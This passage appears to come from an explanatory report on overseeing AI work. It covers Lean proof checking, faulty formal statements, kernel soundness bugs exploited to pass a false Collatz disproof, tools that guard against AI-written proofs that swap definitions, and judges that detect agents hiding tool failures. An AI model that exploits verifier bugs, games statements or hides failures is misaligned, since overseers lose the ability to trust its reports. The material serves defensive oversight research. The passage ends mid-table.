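The same researchers reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an unreliable chat assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. On the specialist exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

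If cross-examining the assistant had been the main reason for the success, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant said. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the assistant gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets the 30% they know plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79% in total. They beat the assistant by nine points without detecting any of its mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

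The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, and questioning the assistant could still have helped with some of them. The pattern also didn't appear on the questions about a long story, where people had too little time to read the whole text and so couldn't rely on what they already knew. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for cross-examination on the exam questions but has little effect on the story result.

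### Explanations and evidence

An overseer can usefully ask whether the help they are getting would look different if the answer were wrong. A fluent explanation of why the payment code is safe might read the same either way. Even an explanation whose facts the overseer can look up may be of little use, because the facts could all be true and the conclusion still false. A test refund that makes the code pay a customer twice is much better evidence, because the overseer can run it on the practice bank and see the result without having to trust the model that suggested it.

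A model can more easily help an overseer reject bad work than accept good work. For example, one test refund can prove that refund code sometimes pays twice. But if a critic finds no such case, the code may not have the bug, or the critic may have missed it. To show that the code never pays twice, the model would have to supply a proof that covers every case.

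## What must people still check when software verifies a mathematical proof?

A proof that covers every case only helps an overseer who can tell whether the proof is right. Proof assistants are programs that check this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps, so they use software. The four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem both have formal proofs. Most recent AI-written formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean.

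### From a statement to a verdict

A Lean user starts with a formal statement, such as "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of the whole statement is a program, called a proof term, that takes such a pair and swaps its halves. A small part of Lean, the proof kernel, checks that the term returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A. The kernel would reject a term that returned the pair unswapped.

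Most proof terms are too long to write by hand, so people and AI models write higher-level instructions that generate them. Lecture notes from MIT call this process "untrusted search", because only the kernel has to be right. The kernel applies the same rules whether the term came from a professor, a language model or blind trial and error, so its check is unaffected by a fluent explanation that can mislead a human reader.

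Proofs also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can report which axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. The report matters because a user can add any statement as an axiom, or leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the word "sorry". The kernel will accept a proof that assumes the theorem it is meant to prove, but the report will list that assumption.

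### How much is left to read

In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of code. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take five months. The theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, takes two lines to state. If the kernel accepts the proof and the axiom report lists no unexpected axioms, those two lines are nearly all that a person has to read.

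Even a two-line statement of a theorem can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that begins "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Buzzard says that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this. If they missed it, nobody could prove the statement, and that failure might lead someone to recheck it.

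Other theorems require people to read much more. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. About 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, contain the definitions that give the theorem's formal statement its meaning. That is nearly three times as long as the refund change that the payment overseer couldn't read in an afternoon. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have reviewed.

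Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks by far the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it. This is reasonable, since a random slip in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

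### Statements that mean something else

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes p and q, so p + q = n. On paper, this equation is equivalent to p + q − n = 0, but in Lean it isn't if the numbers are natural numbers, because a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0 instead. Lean therefore evaluates 3 + 3 − 20 as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy p + q − n = 0 for every even n from 6 upwards.

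Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this quirk to write a misleading version of the conjecture and submitted a proof of it to a public checking service. All six of the service's kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it establishes the statement as written. But 3 + 3 gave the correct total for only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, namely 6, and no improvement to the kernel would prevent this false pass.

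Contradictory assumptions can make a statement easier to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem in CombiBench, a set of formal problems for testing AI models, concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. An early version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so 0 always counted as a smaller period and no sequence could satisfy the requirement. A model could prove the statement by deriving the contradiction, without doing any of the intended mathematics.

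Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found these and many other faults in five widely used sets of problems. They sort them by where they arise:

| Where the fault arises | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Missing or extra conditions | A theorem about finite-dimensional spaces leaves out "finite-dimensional" |
| Translation into Lean | Wrong goal or contradictory assumptions | No sequence can meet the condition on its period |
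| Translation into Lean | Wrong kind of object or wrong definition | "Positive integer" becomes "natural number", which lets in 0 |
| Translation into Lean | Lean's rules for arithmetic | 2 − 3 = 0 and 2/0 = 0 |
| Judging the proof | Accepting a proof that shouldn't count | The proof relies on an improper axiom |
| Upkeep | Changes to Lean or its library | A problem stops compiling, or its meaning shifts |
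| Upkeep | Mistakes in the original problem | The textbook answer has two variables swapped |

Each kind of error needs a different fix. A stricter kernel can't restore a condition missing from the theorem's statement, and reading the statement carefully won't reveal that the testing software accepts improper axioms.

The researchers also wrote programs that look for common hazards, such as a subtraction that might go below 0. Across roughly 10,000 problems, these programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they showed mechanically that something was badly wrong, for instance by finding numbers that disproved the supposed theorem. Some of the problem sets are copies of others and some warnings are false alarms, so the totals aren't error rates.

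If the formal statement is stronger than the intended theorem, it may be false, and a correct proof of the theorem won't establish it. If it is weaker, the kernel can accept a proof of something nobody cares about. Weaker statements are more dangerous for an overseer deciding whether to believe an AI system's claim, because the kernel's verdict looks normal.

### How often experts get the statement wrong

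Checking a statement might still be simple for somebody who knows both the mathematics and Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. Over ten months, the team wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. Team members then reviewed each statement in depth for missing conditions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. Finally, AI models audited every file three times, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again.

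The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, even though specialists had written and reviewed them. The researchers don't describe how serious the mistakes were, and some may have been slight. But these were mostly the easier theorems to state. The team had rated all 207 papers from the period for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 were rated 1 and none were rated 4 or 5, so experts may well do worse on the rest.

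For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. In one theorem, a certain positive number is supposed to be at most some multiple of the logarithm of ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of the sets involved. This is false when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0. The theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. Most of these omissions were trivial, and a human reader would fill them in without noticing, which is probably how they got through peer review.

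Nobody has found further errors in the 50 statements since their release, and by October outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. Those 40 are therefore not false as written, though a proof can't rule out that a statement is too weak.

Larger collections have similar problems. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of open and solved problems that Google DeepMind started, had 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some corrections probably concerned the same statement. The collection's own paper, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues' *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 291 corrected errors and 7,559 statements, but nearly 3,000 of those statements are supporting ones, such as simple tests of definitions.

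An audit of a fixed sample is more informative than either count. After release, Firsching and colleagues examined 100 of their non-open statements and found at least 14 that didn't match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still sound problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended and could have led someone to accept a proof of less than the source stated.

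Most of the 291 corrected errors came from translating the mathematics into Lean. In 140 cases, the formal version misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a stated condition. In 103, the writer had overlooked how Lean represents something. Another nine were syntax errors, such as misplaced brackets. The remaining 39 came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

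All of this assumes that the kernel works. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the conjecture, written with AI assistance, that had no gaps marked "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

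The disproof was false. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and is chief architect of the organisation that maintains it, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out one check, and nanoda made that check but left out a different one. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which meant that the same bug could have been used to "prove" any statement. The maintainers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

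Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug about a week earlier, so the copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A week before the Collatz repair, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher then searched for more using an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through. Two of them also affected people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, unless they also used an outside checker.

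### Is a second kernel worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second, independent checker adds much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He suggests that storing full proof terms for a second checker is a heavy burden, and that the second checker might fail too when it is needed. He would rather put less in the kernel.

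Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake that OpenAI's search found in Lean's kernel. This answers only part of the objection, because researchers had gone looking for those mistakes and nobody had tried to use them to pass off a false theorem. De Moura also argues that the Collatz case supports independent checking, since fooling both programs took two distinct bugs. He is right about the two bugs, but separately written kernels protect mainly against accidental errors, which will rarely make both fail on the same proof. A prover that searches for bugs can write one proof that triggers a bug in each kernel.

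The kernels' independence also matters, as it does for human checkers. Running a third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped in this case. It had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied the relevant part of the design.

By October Lean came with four additional kernels, and a single command could run a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Con-leche has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is free of contradictions. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is somewhat circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so the developers made a second version in another language that uses a different compiler.

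The most thorough checks are the hardest to run on the largest proofs. De Moura says the current way of using outside kernels won't scale to the biggest projects. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion.

### A routine for accepting an AI-written proof

In Lean's manual, *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest author may make mistakes but is trying to produce a valid proof, and for everyday work the marks that Lean's editor shows beside a finished theorem are enough. A malicious proof is written to trick the user or exploit a bug, and AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed are included in this group. This means that the checking procedure should hold up even if the author was trying to cheat, not that any particular model is accused of cheating.

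For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The overseer supplies a file with the trusted statement, and the AI system supplies its proof separately. Comparator processes the proof in a sealed-off environment so that code in the proof can't tamper with the check. It then confirms that the theorem proved is exactly the trusted one, which catches an AI system that changes a definition to make its task easier. It also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to a kernel.

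Put together with the practices that Firsching and colleagues describe, a sensible routine would be:

1. People agree on the formal statement before anyone submits a proof, using reviewed definitions where they exist.
2. They test the definitions on easy cases and have AI systems look for differences from the source, or for a suspiciously short proof or disproof.
3. Someone runs comparator and reads the axiom report.
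4. They check the proof again with up-to-date versions of other kernels.
5. If the proof passes, a person reads the statement once more.

The third and fourth steps suit a weaker overseer well, because somebody who knows no mathematics can run a command and see whether it reports a failure. The other steps need expertise, and the second takes the most investigation. FormalConjectures contains 2,144 small test statements to help with that step. For example, if a new definition of "prime" makes 4 prime, a test that 4 isn't prime will fail long before anyone attempts a hard theorem.

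The last step has been useful, even though it sounds redundant. In 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement turned out to include an unintended extra assumption, but the proof never used it, so the result stood.

### What outside reviewers added

OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows the value of settling the formal statement before attempting a proof. It proves that a flow under an outside force can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. FormalConjectures already contained a formal statement of the problem, and Firsching and colleagues report that OpenAI's proof used it with only technical changes, such as to notation. OpenAI therefore couldn't have picked a convenient version of the question, even by accident.

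OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary mathematical language, but *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to it. An AI system that translates a written proof succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty or vague step with a different argument. The theorem is still proved, because the kernel checked the formal version. But that check doesn't show whether the written argument is correct, and other mathematicians will read and borrow ideas from the written version.

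Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their claim covers all possible texts, and it doesn't show how often a competent translator, human or AI, would make mistakes on a typical paper.

Sometimes the theorem stated in the code is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. Lean's kernel would not catch this mistake, because it checks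 only the proof of the theorem stated in the code.

Buzzard also reviewed Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at the company's request. When he tried to compile the 13 million lines on his own machine, it ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. Most people who might want to repeat that check don't have such a machine, so they would have to trust someone else's report that the proof compiles, even though software verification was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

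## Can formal verification check programs and AI agents?

A proof about software can rule out many faults, but it leaves more to check than a proof of a mathematical theorem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. A company with a proof about its payment code still needs to check that the code runs on a real machine, communicates with a real bank and does what the company intended.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

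In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a method for safely running code from a stranger. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the sender supplies a proof that the code obeys it. The receiver's software derives a logical formula from the code which, if true, guarantees that every instruction obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes this formula. The proof is a certificate, so the sender does the hard work of finding it.

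One of their examples was the packet filter, a small program that decides which network messages an application receives. Suppose a filter may read only inside the message, and every message has at least 64 bytes. If the filter reads the byte at position 13, the formula that the receiver derives from the code must include 13 < length, which follows from length ≥ 64. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the receiver derives a new formula. The old proof will normally fail, but if it still works, the altered code is safe too.

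The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender or understand the filter. But a filter that throws away every message would also pass the check, because the policy covers only how the filter uses memory.

Proving that a program does its job takes a specification of the job. This usually consists of a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. The sorting check described earlier, which tests only whether the output is in order, looks like this as a specification:

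for any two positions i < j, result[i] ≤ result[j].

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has no two positions to compare. Adding requirements one at a time rules out some useless programs but not others:

| Requirement | Useless program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
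| Also as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also contains only items from the input | Repeat the first item | 3, 3, 3 |
| Also contains each item as often as the input does | None | |

"No refund exceeds its charge" has the same weakness, because a program that never pays a refund satisfies it.

Experts also miss such gaps. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the items that two lists share. The specification required every item in the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Software exposed the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. For sorting, one could change the correct answer 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 2, which a specification that checks only order would accept. This method works only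 if someone supplies correct answers and the alterations resemble real mistakes. In Lahiri's view, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

### Where the faults are in verified software

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and writing it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several language models can prove comparable properties in about 20 minutes. The models were tested on part of a decompression program, where one property to prove was that every entry in a lookup table leads to another valid entry. They had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier, and nobody knows yet how well this works for large systems.

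Some verified software is already in commercial use. Lean reports that Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing shared data, uses code verified with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. The code adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. It is well suited to formal proof because the noise must follow an exact mathematical distribution.

The compression library lean-zip shows what a proof can miss. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved in Lean that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that never changed the data. Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked the library. Gopinathan had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't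 know the code was verified. In more than 105 million runs on deliberately strange inputs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

One bug was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives. A tiny file can have a listed size of several exabytes, and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the library.

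The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If a file's stated size is the largest the machine can represent, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct, so no further theorem about compression would have caught the fault. Users also have to trust the proof checker, which can have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

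### A reviewer who never reads a proof

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that relies on this division of labour. In five weeks, Hickey directed AI agents that produced a large body of formal mathematics, a compiler and a processor design. He spent his time deciding what the theorems should state and which designs to pursue, and he reviewed no proofs.

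Formal specifications can be as hard to read as code, so the agents also wrote simpler restatements. Lean checked that each full specification implied its restatement. Everything in the simple version had therefore been proved, though it might omit some of what the agents had proved. Before work began, Hickey wrote down his goals in ordinary language, had agents look for omissions and contradictions, and answered their questions.

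Hickey discloses that Lean's kernel doesn't check every step from the specification to the circuit. For some steps, other software tests whether two descriptions of the circuit are equivalent. In the version he submitted on 10 August, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (memory cells that hold one bit each) came from proof-checked Lean files. AI agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. The chip doesn't exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

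Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's records. The list of other errors caught during the mathematical work reached 256, including claims that went beyond the evidence and mistakes in statements. This supports his decision to concentrate on statements. But he is a specialist in formal methods who once taught at Caltech, so his success doesn't show that a weaker overseer could do the same.

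### Checking a specification through examples

Someone who can't read a formal specification may still know what a program should do in a particular case. Suppose a customer paid 60 euros, got a refund of 40 and now asks for another 40. Anyone on the payment company's customer service team can say that the program should refuse.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this approach with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different version of an AI assistant for each. In every task, the assistant offered five short programs, and the programmer had to find the only correct one. An AI model had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from a standard set of programming problems. The plain version of the assistant showed all five programs. Another version first showed two test cases, each with an input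 and a proposed output, and the programmer judged whether each output was right. The assistant then removed any programs that didn't match those answers. The last version showed only the inputs, and the programmer supplied the outputs.

| What participants did first | Tasks judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only reviewed the programs | 40% |
| Judged proposed outputs | 84% |
| Supplied the outputs | 64% |

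Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants found judging outputs less demanding than reviewing all five programs, and it took no longer. Part of the benefit came from having one or two fewer programs to review.

Participants made more mistakes when they had to work out the answer themselves. One program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been proposed. If a user misjudges a single example, the assistant removes every correct program.

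General rules seem to be harder to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions, lines of code that test whether an output is acceptable. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

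In one example, a function had to return the items that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

In this study, an assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject some correct outputs. People often discover this kind of mistake when correct code fails. An assertion that is too weak, like the order-only rule for sorting, causes no such failure. Participants also rated how fully each assertion described the function, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs the assertion could catch.

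Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. When an explanation left out a condition, people were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with an exact one. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually tried an example that violated it.

### Can people who don't program do this?

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people without programming experience check AI-written code. The tool translates the code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. An AI model flags lines that may not match the user's request, and the user answers questions about them. In a study of about 400 bugs in AI-written code, more than 80% were visible in the English version. The largest group arose because the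 original request left something unspecified.

In large-scale tests, the tool raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the tasks. But AI models with access to the correct solution simulated the users in these tests. The study with real people had eight participants, four of them with little programming experience. The participants solved more tasks with the tool than with Fakhoury and colleagues' method, but the group was too small for a firm comparison.

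The number of questions is also a problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the tool asked roughly one question for every four lines of code. At that rate, the payment company's 2,000-line change would produce about 500 questions. More than half of the questions in the tests led to a correction, so asking fewer could leave mistakes in the code.

Examples can also reveal situations that people hadn't considered. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), people set rules for who could use their devices and data, and software tested the rules with short stories. After reading about a friend of a friend who wanted access, one participant changed "friends" to a list of named people. For five participants, the stories only confirmed the rules they had already written. The method depends on a person or program coming up with a story that exposes the gap in a rule.

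An AI model could read the specification instead, but it makes mistakes too. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written for programming problems. It accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that test cases had shown to be wrong.

### Turning an agent's instructions into logic

An agent's conduct can have a specification too. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, describe a system that checks the record of what an agent did against the instructions it received:

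1. A language model breaks the instruction into small facts to establish.
2. Ordinary software reads facts such as prices and dates from the record. A language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the relevant part of the record each time.
3. The system writes the requirements as logical constraints in Dafny, a language for verified programs.
4. A solver called Z3 decides whether the facts satisfy the constraints.

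Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts before the flight arrives, so FormalJudge rejects the booking.

This example from the paper also contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the constraint requires only that it start no earlier. The solver would correctly accept a stay starting on 18 March under the constraint as written, but the traveller would have nowhere to sleep for two nights.

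Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a model that judged the whole record directly and with one that wrote its own checking program in Python. All three used Claude Opus 4.5. These are the average accuracies across seven agents:

| Test | Direct judgement | Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Keeping to users' constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
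| Reporting failures honestly | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

A model with 7 billion parameters also reached more than 90% accuracy on the honesty test when it used FormalJudge to check an agent with 72 billion. This is encouraging for weaker overseers, although the test suits the method unusually well. The researchers broke the agents' tools and looked for agents that gave a full answer without mentioning the failure. Almost the same behavior counts as deception under one of FormalJudge's rules.

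For the other two tests, the reference answers came from AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The scores therefore partly measure agreement between models, which could share the same mistakes.

Language models still decide what to check and how to express it. When software can't settle a question by reading a field, a language model answers it. On the honesty test, for instance, a model decides whether the agent's answer was "substantive" and whether it admitted a problem. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these steps. They correctly describe the solver as immune to persuasion, but a misleading answer could still persuade the model that supplies the facts.

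Most of the improvement may come from asking narrow questions and combining the answers by a fixed rule, rather than from the formal proof. Once the system has the trip's cost ($750) and the limit ($800), ordinary software can compare them as reliably as a theorem prover. The comparison with Python doesn't settle this, because in that version the model had to devise the whole check itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

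FormalJudge checks what an agent has already done. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose getting a guarantee before an AI system acts. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is accurate, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

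For the refund code, the world model would describe how the bank responds to requests, including late replies. The specification might be that no customer gets back more than they paid. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every sequence of replies the model allows. The real bank ignores a repeated request only if it has the same reference number. If the world model wrongly assumes that the bank ignores all repeated requests, the verifier can prove that the code is safe even though it refunds some customers twice.

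Critics doubt that anyone can write good enough models and specifications for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that people can't model the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't make anyone ill, for example, someone would need an extraordinarily detailed model of human biology. Social harms are hard even to define. A company can specify the largest refund its agent may pay, but it would struggle to write a formula that distinguishes persuading a customer from manipulating one.

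Proponents reply that a specification need only cover a limited task and its worst outcomes, not everything people value. The world model can also allow for many possible responses instead of predicting one, and the system can switch to a simpler backup when events contradict the model. Engineers already certify aircraft using imperfect models and safety margins.

Formal verification works well for systems with limited, well-understood effects. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that an agent can't break a written policy if a monitor intercepts all its relevant actions, though the guarantee excludes mistakes in the policy and actions that bypass the monitor. Verification is less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people or runs a laboratory. A cautious formal model of such a system might have to allow for so many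 outcomes that the verifier could prove almost nothing useful, while a less cautious one might omit a harmful outcome. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem, because people still have to judge whether the model describes the world accurately.

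## How well do weaker AI models carry out simple checks?

Most AI output has no formal specification, and there is too much of it for people to read, so companies often have a second AI model, called a judge model, check the first. The judge may be much smaller and cheaper than the model it checks. The payment company could have a judge model answer every question on its checklist for each code change. Unlike a person, the model wouldn't get careless after the fiftieth change, but it could still answer questions wrongly, and the checklist could contain the wrong questions.

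### From one mark to a list of questions

The simplest instruction for a judge model is something like "mark this summary from 1 to 5". Models differ in how readily they give a 5, so switching judges can change which summaries pass. CheckEval (Lee et al., 2025) replaces the single mark with yes/no questions. "Is the summary coherent?" might become "Does each sentence follow from the one before?" and "Does the summary avoid contradicting itself?" A judge that misinterprets one question will probably still answer most of the others sensibly.

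Someone then has to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a judge model reviews the refund change and gives these three:

| Question | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code refuse a refund larger than the charge? | 5 | No |
| Does every refund create an entry in the accounts? | 3 | Yes |
| Does the customer get a clear message? | 2 | Yes |

Counting the yes answers gives 67%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common alternative, which divides the total weight of the criteria the work meets by the total of all positive weights, giving 5/10, or 50%, here. If the change has to pass every question, it fails. Requiring it to pass every question is the right rule for deciding whether to install this code, because a clear message doesn't make up for paying customers too much.

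A company can also learn the rule from human ratings. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, trained a statistical model that uses four language models' yes/no answers to a checklist to predict people's ratings of summaries. When each language model gave a single overall mark, two models' marks differed on average by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. With the checklist and the trained statistical model, the gap fell to 0.16. Some of this improvement may come from the training itself, since a statistical model trained to minimise its error avoids extreme scores, and scores near the middle can't differ by much.

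Judges can agree and still be wrong, though. For coherence, counting the yes answers gave scores further from the human ratings than the single overall mark did. The trained combiner came closest to the human ratings on all four qualities tested, but it needs such ratings to learn from. The study also covered only one collection of summaries.

The order in which a judge writes its answer matters too. Many developers have the judge write a short critique before each true/false verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested two fairly small judges and found that putting the verdict first was the most accurate option in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak model's mistaken critique may lead it to a mistaken verdict. But compared with critique-first judging, this order recognised more of the criteria that a response met and fewer of those it failed. An overseer who is mainly worried about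 false acceptance might therefore prefer the critique first. (The "correct" verdicts in this study were the majority view of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with them.)

### Which models does a checklist help?

A decision model is a cheaper kind of judge. It takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models in autumn 2026, including Jev, which made the approach popular.

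In the plain version of the test, a model chose the best of several responses to the same request. In the checklist version, it looked at each response separately and answered six general questions, such as whether the response was complete, and three to six specific ones that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for that request. These are the results for two weaker and two stronger models on LLMBar, which has two responses per request, and RewardBench 2, which has four:

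| Decision model | LLMBar, plain choice | LLMBar, checklist | RewardBench 2, plain choice | RewardBench 2, checklist |
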